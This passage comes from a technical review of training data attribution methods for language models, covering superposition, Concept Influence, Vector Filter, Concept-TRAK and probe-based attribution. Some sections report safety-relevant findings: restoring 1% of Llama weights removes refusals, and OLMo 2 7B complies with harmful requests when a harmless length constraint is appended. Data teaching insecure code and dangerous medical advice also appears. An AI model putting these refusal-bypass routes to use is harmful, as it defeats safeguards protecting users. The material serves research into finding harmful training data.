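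Compressing the gradients can also create overlap that the model doesn't have. Sindlinger and colleagues used random projections to reduce both sides of each weight matrix's gradient to 64 dimensions. Two perpendicular input directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$ after this projection. By comparison, the typical overlap between two features would be about 0.03 in a 1,024-dimensional layer with 10,240 evenly spread features. Compression errors should partly average out over the model's many weight matrices if each has its own projection. Researchers who find credit shared between unrelated features in compressed gradients should repeat the calculation with uncompressed ones before attributing the error to superposition.

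### How much could random overlap explain?

We can use the geometry from the previous section to estimate how many unrelated sentences random overlap would put in the top ten. Suppose each sentence and each query activates 20 features at equal strength, in a layer with 1,024 dimensions and ten times as many features. If the overlaps have random signs, the cross terms between a query and an unrelated sentence typically add up to about 0.6 of the credit from one shared feature.

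Among five million unrelated sentences, a few will have unusually large totals by chance. If the totals follow a bell curve, the tenth largest will be about 4.6 times the typical size, or 2.7 times the credit from one shared feature. Sentences that share just one feature with the query would then rarely reach the top ten. But in the Wikipedia model, about 85% of K-FAC's top ten results named at least one of the right entities, so this calculation predicts far more unrelated results than Sindlinger and colleagues found.

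The most likely reason is that a real score combines many layers. If the cross terms varied independently across the model's 24 layers, their typical size would fall from 0.6 to 0.12 of the shared credit, and the tenth largest would be a little over half of the shared credit. A sentence naming the right entity would then usually score highest. However, feature directions may persist from one layer to the next, in which case the cross terms would cancel less. The error signals and the inverse Hessian could also reduce the cross terms.

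The observed rankings can therefore look mostly sensible even if superposition is present. Its effect could be larger when no training sentence has much in common with the query, or when a developer adds up scores over a large group.

### Interference in trained weights

The most direct evidence that superposition has unwanted effects in trained models comes from studies of interference weights, the by-product connections between overlapping features. In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues showed that some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not remove the interference.

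In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model had a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to find the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. They expressed the middle of the network in terms of features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

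The largest positive connection from the token "IN" to any output was to the next-token prediction "utions". Yet "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data, so the connection could only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues infer that it exists because the model's connections have to share a small number of dimensions. If each connection could have been trained separately, there would have been no reason for this one to become large. Tokens and outputs are known in advance, so the example doesn't depend on a transcoder having found the right features.

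The connection from "IN" to "utions" had very little effect on the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each connection changes the output probabilities, and this one scored about a thousand times lower than the strongest connections from "IN", because other parts of the model usually outweighed it. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token. The strongest connections were nearly all helpful, and in each part of the model, the strongest helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Connections with mid-sized effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

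These results fit the earlier point that error signals limit cross-feature credit in the output layer. Suppose the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.001 after "IN", and the query is the log-probability of the correct token, "E". The query's error signal for "utions" is only −0.001, so a training example that teaches "utions" after some other token gets almost no credit through that signal, even if the example's input direction overlaps with that of "IN".

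The protection is incomplete, since a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had harmful connections among its more influential ones. Earlier layers have no equally simple limit. Interference in a finished model shows only that overlap affects predictions. Turner and colleagues didn't trace any connection to the training examples that strengthened it, so we can't use their study to estimate how many attribution errors overlap causes.

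Studies that attribute behaviour to parts of a model have the same limitation. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a model's components or weights by repeatedly choosing how many to keep, intervening on the rest, and adjusting the ranking to preserve the chosen behaviour. They found that restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction tuning removed refusals while keeping the model's capabilities. Refusal must therefore depend on changes at least partly separable from those behind other abilities. But each of those weights can carry many overlapping features, and the ranking doesn't identify which training examples changed them.

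### Varying the overlap directly

None of these experiments changed how much two features overlap while keeping the training text the same and then compared the scores with retraining, so we can't measure superposition's share of misattribution. The evidence suggests that shared words and related properties account for most of the visibly wrong choices in *Under the Influence*, and that superposition has at most a modest direct role in the paper's top-ten lists. The evidence is much weaker for small errors spread over many examples.

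A direct test could use two families of invented facts, such as the employers of one set of fictional people and the home towns of another. The families would share no distinctive words and never appear in the same document. A developer could then:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a model on identical text, with an extra term in the loss that pushes the average activation directions of the two families towards a chosen overlap.
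2. Check that the overlap has changed in the layers used for attribution, and that gradient lengths and performance on the facts have stayed about the same.
3. Compute how much each method credits the second family for queries about the first.
4. Fine-tune again from the same starting point without training on the second family, keeping the overlap fixed by using its prompts only in the extra term.
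5. Compare the predicted and actual changes for each level of overlap, using uncompressed gradients and many random seeds.

Since the text is identical in every copy, shared wording and co-occurring properties can't explain a trend. The two-feature read-out from the previous section predicts what the trend should look like. The table shows the effect of an example about the second feature on a query about the first, divided by the effect of an example about the first feature with the same residual. Each feature appears in half of the examples.

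| Overlap | Single-step score | Inverse Hessian with damping of 0.1 | Retraining to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0 |

If the scores grew with overlap while the effect of retraining stayed near zero, superposition would be causing attribution errors. If both grew, the scores would be correct and the problem would be relevance. If neither changed much, bad rankings would probably have another cause.

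Two families can become separate in a wide layer, so the experiment also needs a version with more features than dimensions. A toy model would be the easiest place to start. With 60 evenly spread features and widths of 60, 30 and 20, the squared cross-feature credit should be 0, 1 and 2 times a feature's own squared credit, respectively, even with the exact inverse Hessian. In a linear model, retraining should show the same growth, so the scores would stay accurate but become less relevant. A nonlinear model could behave differently if it filters out interference.

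The number of runs matters as much as the design. Suppose removing the second family changes the query by 0.05 nats, and results from runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. With 128 runs on each side, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0125 nats, a quarter of the effect. Those 256 runs are feasible if each one trains a toy model or briefly fine-tunes a small language model.

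## How can training data be credited for a concept direction?

Since the loss on an answer depends on more than the behaviour that interests the developer, Kowal and colleagues use a concept direction as the query instead. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the model's activations at a chosen layer on text $x$, and let $v$ be a fixed vector that stands for a concept such as "evil". The query is then

$$q(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta)$$

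The method still needs a text $x$. Kowal and colleagues sample answers from the fine-tuned model, have a second language model grade how strongly each one shows the trait, and average the query's gradient over the highest-graded few. They read the concept at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

This changes one of the two factors in a linear layer's gradient dot product. If the layer's output adds directly to $a$, the query's backward signal is now $v$ for any query text. Examples no longer get credit through the output layer merely for sharing the query's next word, because the query doesn't depend on that layer. But the other factor, $h_q \cdot h_z$, is unchanged, so shared wording and overlapping features in the inputs can still affect the score.

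The new query also fails to directly credit training examples for teaching later layers to act on a concept that the model already represents, because only parameters before the chosen layer can change $a$.

Raising a concept's reading is also different from changing what the model writes. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, made the same change of query to trace which internal components produce a probe's score. When they switched off the components of the language model Gemma 2 2B that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next token, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the model's top next token never changed. Switching off the components that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the average score at 101.8.

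The separation was incomplete. Many components contributed to both, and switching off the truthfulness probe's components changed a quarter of the tokens. Still, a model can recognise a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continue the report neutrally. Training data that taught it to recognise toxicity could therefore score highly on a toxicity direction without making its answers more toxic.

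### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Concept Influence puts the new query into the ordinary influence function:

$$-\nabla_\theta q^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The same derivation applies, with the same assumptions that changes are small and training has finished. It also treats $v$ as fixed, so if removing data would rotate the model's representation of evil, the query would still measure the old direction. Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC for the curvature. In most experiments they include only the attention layers, which performed about as well as the others and needed less memory.

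They then derive faster methods through a series of approximations. The first drops the Hessian, which leaves the single-step score $-\nabla q \cdot \nabla L$. This score can still be derived for one small training step, but it is only a heuristic for retraining, and Kowal and colleagues describe earlier results with it as mixed. Dropping the Hessian also removes the inverse Hessian's correction for overlapping features.

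The next step is exact. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ contain the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, on the query text and the training example, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations. The chain rule gives

$$-\nabla q \cdot \nabla L = -v^\top J_q J_z^\top g_z = -v^\top K g_z$$

The cross-input kernel $K = J_q J_z^\top$ describes how a parameter change made for the example affects $a$ on the query text. The product $J_z^\top g_z$ omits the gradient for parameters in later layers, whose effect on the loss doesn't go through $a$. This omission makes no difference here because the query's gradient is zero for those parameters.

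Kowal and colleagues then set $K$ to the identity matrix, which leaves $-v \cdot g_z$. They do this for efficiency, and no derivation supports it. For a single linear layer and one token per text, the kernel is

$$K = (h_q \cdot h_z)\, I$$

Replacing the kernel $K$ with the identity assumes that every training example's input overlaps equally with the query's. This removes credit that comes from overlapping input features, but also credit for features that the two texts really share. Suppose example A has an input overlap of 1 with the query and $-v \cdot g_z = 1$, while example B has an overlap of 0.3 and $-v \cdot g_z = 2$. The single-step scores are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, but without the kernel they are 1 and 2, so B ranks above A. If B's overlap were negative, training on B would lower the query's component along $v$, but the simplified score would still be positive. In a deeper network,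 earlier layers add terms to $K$ that also mix directions.

From this point on, the query text no longer appears in the score. The method compares each training example with the concept direction alone.

Projection Difference replaces the activation gradient with a difference between two responses to the same prompt. If $y$ is the response in the training data and $y'$ is the response the model itself generates, the score is

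$$v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$$

Chen and colleagues had already proposed this score in 2025, in work on "persona vectors" (directions for character traits). Kowal and colleagues connect it to the gradient by arguing that a large loss gradient goes with a large difference between the two sets of activations. The connection would be exact if training minimised half the squared distance between them, because the negative gradient would then equal the difference. Language model training instead maximises the probability of the next token, so their argument is a heuristic.

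The difference can underestimate or overestimate how much the model would learn from a training response. If the training response is already the model's most likely response, the difference is zero, even if that response has a probability of only one half and training would still raise it. The difference may also be large when the training response is a paraphrase that is just as likely under the model as its own response, although there is little for the model to learn.

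Vector Filter also drops the generated response, leaving $v \cdot a(x,y)$. This saves the time spent generating responses but loses the comparison with what the model already does. Suppose the training response and the model's own response to one prompt both read 5 on the evil direction, while for another prompt the training response reads 3 and the model's reads 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, but Projection Difference gives it 0 and the second example 3. The two methods agree on the ranking only when the model's own responses have about the same reading for every prompt. Kowal and colleagues also caution that an example can score highly on Vector Filter because it resembles what the model already writes.

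The table shows what each step gives up and the time Kowal and colleagues measured for 1,000 examples. These times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Score | Formula | What the latest step gives up | Basis for the step | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | $-\nabla q^\top H^{-1} \nabla L$ | Credit for changes in later layers | Derivation | 1,170 |
| No Hessian | $-v^\top K g_z$ | Curvature | Derivation for one step, heuristic for retraining | Not reported |
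| No kernel | $-v \cdot g_z$ | Similarity between the example and the query text | Heuristic | Not reported |
| Projection Difference | $v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$ | The training gradient | Heuristic | 142 |
| Vector Filter | $v \cdot a(x,y)$ | The model's existing behaviour | Heuristic | 57 |

The signs in the table differ from those in the paper. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in the general influence function but leave it out of Concept Influence and the gradient formulas that follow. As written, those formulas give the highest scores to examples that weaken the concept. Projection Difference is correct without a minus sign, because training moves the activations against the loss gradient and therefore towards the training response. The paper links the two with a proportionality sign, which is correct only if the constant is negative. Removing the top-ranked examples and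 retraining did reduce the trait, so their code presumably uses the right sign, but anyone working from the formulas has to restore the minus sign.

Projection Difference and Vector Filter need only the base model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning, as Kowal and colleagues point out. For the same reason, neither score contains information about how training went.

### Crediting a probe's predictions

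Konz, Godfrey and colleagues applied TRAK to the output of a probe in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), three years before Concept Influence. They trained 20 copies of a small image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In each copy, they froze the layers up to a chosen point and fitted a linear probe for one of two concepts, either snakes or a visual pattern in which fine detail borders a smooth area. They then treated the frozen layers and the probe as a single classifier and used TRAK to score the original training images by their effect on its predictions.

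Each copy needs a newly fitted probe because a model trained from a new random start may represent snakes along a different direction. If it does, we could not use a vector from the old model to find how the new one represents snakes.

Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the classifiers and fitted new probes. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept. They took this as evidence that networks learn concepts from many examples rather than a few.

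But scores that picked irrelevant images would have produced the same result. The measure was also insensitive. The new snake probes were still trained on a separate, unaltered set with about 2,200 snake photographs, so they could succeed if the layer had any features that distinguish snakes from other things. The validation set for the visual pattern had only 20 images. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that TRAK identified the images responsible for either concept.

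### Concepts within a generated image

Someone who owns the rights to a cartoon character may want to know which training images taught a model to draw that character, regardless of style. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this kind of question. It works on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and repeatedly predicting which part of the current image is noise.

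Let $\epsilon(x_t, c)$ be the predicted noise for a noisy image $x_t$ and a prompt $c$. To isolate the character Pikachu, the method compares the predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". Their difference, $\Delta$, shows how the concept changes the prediction. The concept loss pulls the model's prediction further along $\Delta$, and its gradient is proportional to

$$-J^\top \Delta$$

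where $J$ contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the parameters. This has the same form as the gradient of Kowal and colleagues' query, $J_q^\top v$, apart from the sign, because one is a loss and the other is an activation. The direction now belongs to the model's output instead of a hidden layer, and the method computes a new one for every noisy image. The final score needs no minus sign, since both of its gradients come from losses.

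Concept-TRAK also replaces the training loss with one that pushes predictions towards the training image with less noise. This makes the gradients more stable, but they are not the gradients that trained the model, so the score is no longer directly tied to the effect of a training step.

The main test used red and blue triangles and circles, with all red triangles left out of training. The model then generated red triangles, and each method had to find training images with the same shape or colour. On average, 85% of Concept-TRAK's top ten images had the right property, compared with at most 50% for the three earlier methods. When the model generated a combination it had seen in training, Concept-TRAK and two of the earlier methods scored 100%.

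The 50% is the highest average the earlier methods could reach on this test, because they produce one ranking per generated image and no training image is both red and a triangle. Each image in the top ten can therefore count for shape or colour but not both. Two of these methods returned only triangles, so they scored 100% for shape and 0% for colour. A second test used photographs of faces and left out every smiling man with glasses. Concept-TRAK scored 97% and the best earlier method 67%, which is again the highest average one ranking can reach when every training image lacks at least one of the three properties. These results show that each concept needs its own query, but they don't show that Concept-TRAK's scores are more accurate in general.

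In an appendix, Park, Lai and colleagues improved the earlier methods' query by averaging gradients over 256 generated images that shared a concept but otherwise differed. All the methods they compared then scored 100% on faces. On a benchmark of objects and styles, Concept-TRAK scored 91%, against 89.5% and 89% for two earlier methods. Averaging cancels whatever the images don't share, much as paired sentences did for grammar. This suits questions about a concept in general, but not questions about how the concept appears in a particular image.

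Less noisy gradients also account for much of the improvement. In a test on 48 samples, plain TRAK placed 4% of the known source images in its top ten, and adding the concept query raised this to 26%. Altering the training loss, removing randomness from the noisy images and scaling every gradient to length one then raised it to 95.5%. Of these three changes, the scaling made the biggest difference, although that could depend on the order in which they were added.

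All of these tests measure relevance. Park, Lai and colleagues argue that the linear datamodeling score doesn't suit concepts, because a model can still learn about glasses after losing half its training images, and because retraining dozens of text-to-image models takes too much compute. Their objection is reasonable, but counterfactual accuracy has not been tested.

### Does a concept direction escape superposition?

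Interference also affects concept directions. Suppose the evil direction has length one and overlaps by 0.3 with a feature for courtroom language. A training text with the evil feature at strength 1 has a reading of 1. A text with no evil content but courtroom language at strength 4 has a reading of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, so Vector Filter ranks the second text above the first.

Projection Difference cancels this error if the model's own response contains as much courtroom language as the training response. If only the training response contains it, the full 1.2 remains. Concept Influence has a similar problem with examples that teach the model courtroom language. Strengthening that feature raises $v \cdot a$, so the score can predict $v \cdot a$ perfectly and still be wrong about the concept.

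A better choice of $v$ can remove the error when there are only two features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction that a feature adds to the activations from the direction that best measures it. We can call these the writing direction and the reading direction. Elhage and colleagues had described features with their own directions as easy for the next layer to read, but Garg and colleagues treat representing a feature linearly and reading it linearly as separate claims. With writing directions $W_j$ and feature strengths $x_j$, a reading direction $b_i$ gives

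$$b_i \cdot h = \sum_j x_j \, (b_i \cdot W_j)$$

To read feature $i$ cleanly, the reading direction $b_i$ must satisfy $b_i \cdot W_i = 1$ and have a dot product of zero with every other writing direction. The reading directions don't have to be at right angles to each other.

Suppose the evil feature has writing direction $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and courtroom language has $W_2 = (0.3, 0.954)$. The reading direction $b_1 = (1, -0.314)$ has a dot product of 1 with $W_1$ and 0 with $W_2$, so courtroom language of any strength no longer affects the reading. The angle between $b_1$ and $W_1$ is 17 degrees. At an overlap of 0.9, the angle would be 64 degrees and $b_1$ would be 2.3 times as long as $W_1$, which would also amplify any noise along $b_1$. The difference between reading and writing directions matters less when overlaps are small, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024)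 notes that almost perpendicular feature directions can sometimes serve as their own reading directions.

Garg and colleagues show that the two directions can differ much more than this. In their construction, all writing directions share one large component, and all reading directions share a different one. With suitable vector lengths, two features' writing directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's own reading and writing directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. Each feature is still easy to read with its reading direction, but a dot product with its writing direction would be about 10 when that feature is active and about 9 when any other feature is active instead. Vector Filter would therefore mostly measure how many features a text contains. They prove that this can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to one, but they don't measure how closely trained language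 models resemble the construction.

The attribution query should use the reading direction, because it measures how much of the concept is present. The writing direction is for adding the concept to a model's activations to see the effect. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make the same division for image networks, using one direction to show where a concept appears in an image and the other to show how the prediction responds to it. A sparse autoencoder also has separate reading and writing weights for each entry, so a developer who takes $v$ from an autoencoder has to choose between the two sets of weights.

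A reading with the overlap removed may still differ from what the model uses. If the next layer reads evil along $W_1$, courtroom language pushes the model's behaviour in that direction, and a query based on that reading would miss this effect.

### What a difference in means picks up

A common way to find a concept direction is to average the activations on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. Doumanoglou and colleagues use a model that shows what this estimates. It writes the activations as $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, where $s$ is the concept's writing direction, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. They estimate $s$ by dividing the covariance between $x$ and $\alpha$ by the variance of $\alpha$. Substituting the model into this formula gives

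$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,\alpha)}{\mathrm{var}(\alpha)} = s + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{var}(\alpha)}\, d$$

When $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, the left side equals the difference in means. This difference equals the writing direction only if $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are uncorrelated, which is an assumption of the model. If another feature tends to occur with the concept, the estimate includes part of that feature's direction.

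Suppose 80% of the evil texts used to build the direction contain courtroom language at strength 1, compared with 30% of the others. The difference in means is then $W_1 + 0.5\,W_2$. The table shows how the three choices of $v$ score the two earlier texts, using Vector Filter and an overlap of 0.3.

| Choice of $v$ | Evil at strength 1 | Courtroom language at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing direction | 1 | 1.2 |
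| Reading direction | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 1.15 | 3.2 |

Correlation causes more error than overlap in this example, and that error would remain without superposition. If the two writing directions were at right angles, the difference in means would still give 1 for the evil text and 2 for the courtroom one. Choosing contrasting texts with equal amounts of courtroom language helps, but collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't. A developer who finds irrelevant examples at the top of a concept ranking should therefore check the texts used to compute the direction before concluding that the model's geometry is the cause.

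A trained linear classifier can do better than a difference in means, because it can learn from texts that contain one of the two features without the other. It can't separate features that always occur together in its training texts. Making several concept directions perpendicular to one another, as Palit and colleagues do with their four probes, controls the overlap between those probes, but each can still respond to any of the model's other features.

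### Why some interference always remains

When there are more features than dimensions, the reading directions cannot all respond only to their own features. Let $W$ hold the writing directions of $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, and let $B$ hold their reading directions. The entry $R_{ij}$ of $R = B^\top W$ is the response of reading direction $i$ to feature $j$.

1. Clean readings would make $R$ the identity matrix, which has rank $n$.
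2. Every vector in $B$ and $W$ has only $d$ entries, so the rank of $R$ is at most $d$. If $n$ is larger than $d$, $R$ can't be the identity.
3. Scale each reading so that it responds to its own feature with strength 1. The diagonal of $R$ then adds up to $n$. For a matrix of rank at most $d$, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least $n^2/d$.
4. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this total. The squared interference is therefore at least $n(n-d)/d$, or $(n-d)/d$ per feature on average.

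This is the same minimum that applied to cross-feature credit, and it holds for any choice of reading directions. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a direction that reads only the first must be perpendicular to the other two. Those two span the plane, so the only vector perpendicular to both is the zero vector. A feature can have a clean reading if a dimension of the layer is reserved for it, but the remaining features must then share fewer dimensions.

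Shi and colleagues show that choosing reading directions freely can reduce the average error in estimating feature strengths. If the features are evenly spread, equally variable and uncorrelated, reading along their writing directions gives $n/d$ times the lowest possible error. But the better readings reduce the error by shrinking the signal and the interference by the same factor, so the ratio between the two doesn't change, and neither does any ranking based on a single reading.

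The effect of the remaining interference depends on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$ to read every possible combination of $k$ active features to a fixed accuracy, while a nonlinear decoder needs a width roughly proportional to $k$. These requirements cover the worst combination. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any one fixed combination, a width proportional to $k \log n$ is enough for linear readings to succeed with high probability.

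Ranking texts selects extreme cases. With random overlaps in a layer of 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, 20 unrelated features at strength 1 typically change a concept's reading by about 0.07. If these errors follow a bell curve, the largest among a million texts would be about 0.33, still well below the reading of 1 from a text that contains the concept. A text without the concept would need unusually strong features, or many features that overlap with the concept in the same direction, to reach 1.

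Random overlap is most misleading when the training data don't contain the concept, because the texts with the most interference then rank highest.

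## Do concept-based and gradient-based rankings agree, and which better predicts retraining?

Kowal and colleagues tested their scores on one dataset that comes close to this case, a set of school arithmetic problems from the standard GSM8K collection in which half of the solutions are wrong. Arithmetic errors aren't evil, so an evil direction has nothing to detect in them. The other three datasets cover political opinions, medical advice and computer code. Half of the responses in each are bad, including invented conspiracies, advice to skip insulin doses and code with security holes.

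The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset for one pass. A second language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and sycophancy. The researchers ranked the training examples with ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter, removed examples from the top or bottom of each ranking, and retrained the models. If a ranking is good, the trait score falls when the top examples are removed and rises when the bottom examples are removed.

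### Retraining on half-bad datasets

The rankings mostly had the expected effects. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on all of the insecure-code data, and roughly ten times as high after training on only a highly ranked subset. A ranking could produce part of that increase just by separating bad code from good, because half of the full dataset is good code.

Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and both traits, but it wasn't always the best method overall. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. They suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so subtracting the model's own response helped find examples that would make it more sycophantic. Vector Filter worked well for Llama, especially for sycophancy on the same two datasets.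 The insecure code dataset did not make Llama misaligned at all, so removing examples from it could not test a ranking for evil in that model.

On the GSM8K mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the bad examples. Projection Difference could succeed where Vector Filter failed, but was less reliable there than the gradient-based methods. One likely reason is that when no solution contains the concept, Vector Filter ranks them by whatever else affects the reading, such as interference or wording. Projection Difference removes some of this by subtracting the model's own solution to the same problem. A gradient score can also pick up an indirect effect, in which training on wrong sums changes parameters that affect evil answers. The results fit this explanation, but Kowal and colleagues did not measure interference, so the results don't show how much of the failure it caused.

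Part of Concept Influence's lead over ordinary influence functions may also come from a better-specified query. For the influence functions, Kowal and colleagues used the loss on the answers that the judge graded most evil, but that loss also depends on the answers' topics and phrasing. Concept Influence used the same answers but measured them along a direction built for the trait. Paulo and colleagues showed with their career-advice query that a loss can be made more specific by giving aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs. Comparing Concept Influence with influence functions that use this kind of query would be a harder test.

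### A result in favour of the simplest score

Vector Filter did best when Kowal and colleagues moved from constructed datasets to ordinary post-training data. They used the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, in which about 2–3% of the messages are toxic. They wanted to teach the base model Qwen2-7B to follow instructions without making it more evil, so they ranked the conversations by estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained the model on those ranked safest. They measured instruction following with MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

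| Training data | Evil score | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% according to Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when more than 10% of the data was kept. When very little was kept, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the error bars.

An evil direction should detect toxic messages without help from gradients, so this result is compatible with the failure on GSM8K. The differences are small, however, with evil scores ranging from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on a small subset also changes the model less, which by itself would tend to keep the evil score near its starting value, so only comparisons between methods at the same data fraction show which ranking is better.

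On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter was also 20.4 times as fast as ordinary influence functions, and Projection Difference was 8.2 times as fast. Concept Influence took about as long as ordinary influence functions because both need a gradient for every training example. If these times grow in proportion to the data, scoring 378,000 examples would take about 6 hours with Vector Filter and 123 hours with Concept Influence, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

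### How similar the rankings are

The four methods often disagreed about individual examples. On three of the four datasets (all but medical advice), Concept Influence scores correlated with ordinary influence function scores at between 0.37 and 0.45. If two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, their top fifths share about 38% of their examples, compared with 20% by chance.

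This disagreement must come from the query, because both methods multiply a query gradient by the same preconditioned training gradient. Changing the query from a loss to a concept direction replaced most of the top fifth, even though the training data, curvature estimate and fine-tuned model stayed the same.

Concept Influence also tended to agree with Projection Difference and Vector Filter more than ordinary influence functions did. It uses gradients, as influence functions do, but shares its direction $v$ with the two simpler methods. Kowal and colleagues conclude that methods with and without gradients measure fundamentally different kinds of influence. Their correlations suggest that whether a method uses a loss or a direction matters at least as much as whether it uses gradients.

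The researchers grouped the training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features they activated, to compare the kinds of text each method scored highest. One query was an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. When the researchers removed whole groups and retrained, the groups selected using Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score.

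The paper also reports that the top group's Concept Influence score was nearly 2,000 times the highest influence-function score. That ratio is not very informative, because one query is measured in units of activation and the other in units of loss. Doubling the length of $v$ would double the Concept Influence score without changing the ranking.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared a wider range of methods. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random documents with 12 methods from four families:

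- **Gradients:** plain dot products, dot products of gradients scaled to length one, dot products of gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser, and an influence function.
- **The model's internal states:** the final layer's activations at the last token, their average over all tokens, and a summary of attention patterns.
- **Embeddings:** similarity according to two separate models trained to compare texts.
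- **Shared words:** BM25 and two other measures of word overlap.

None of the 12 methods uses a concept direction. The methods based on internal states come closest, but they compare whole activation vectors, so their comparisons reflect everything two texts have in common.

Methods within a family were more alike than methods from different families. One measure of agreement is how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods within a family consistently exceeded 75%. Among pairs from different families, only those between embeddings and shared words exceeded 65%. This clustering was fairly stable across models and datasets, but agreement within a family depended on the task. On the general instruction data, the Adam-adjusted score predicted the influence function's ordering of two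 documents only 56% of the time, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other tasks.

Schoenegger and Roth also found high predictability between gradient similarity and the influence function despite a negligible average correlation between their rankings. They interpret this as agreement about pairs of documents without agreement about the whole ranking. But for one query, the two measures are nearly the same thing. Let $s$ be the share of document pairs that two methods put in the same order. Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures they used, is then

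$$\tau = s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$$

if there are no ties. Their predictor is a logistic regression whose only input is the difference between the first method's two scores. It has one weight and no intercept, so all it can learn is whether the second method uses the same order or the reverse. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy is the larger of $s$ and $1-s$, which equals

$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a $\tau$ of either 0.5 or −0.5, and 65% corresponds to 0.3 or −0.3. Accuracy can be high while the average correlation is near zero if the two methods rank examples in the same order for some queries and in reverse for others. A developer would not count a reversed ranking as agreement, since removing its top examples would remove the ones the other method ranks lowest. The predictability figures are thus an upper limit on how well one method can replace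 another.

Rankings from the same method can also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues computed gradient similarities for their bad-advice datasets with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. The rank correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and some were negative on career and educational advice. Different random seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the lower correlations between models.

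When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo after filtering its training data with another model's scores, misalignment generally changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. Differences in how the models arrange their features could be one reason, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and what they had already learned.

### A comparison in preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides the most informative direct comparison. It computes a concept score and a gradient score from the same information about the behaviour, then retrains the model. The model studied is OLMo 2 7B, which its developers had trained on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

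After this training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It almost always refused the same request without the addition, and the earlier checkpoint almost always refused both versions. Nobody had planted the behaviour. In many of the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri traced it to, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

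Their concept score works as follows:

1. Collect 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour, and pair a harmful response to each with a harmless one.
2. Run both responses through the earlier checkpoint, average the activations at layer 20 over each response, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.
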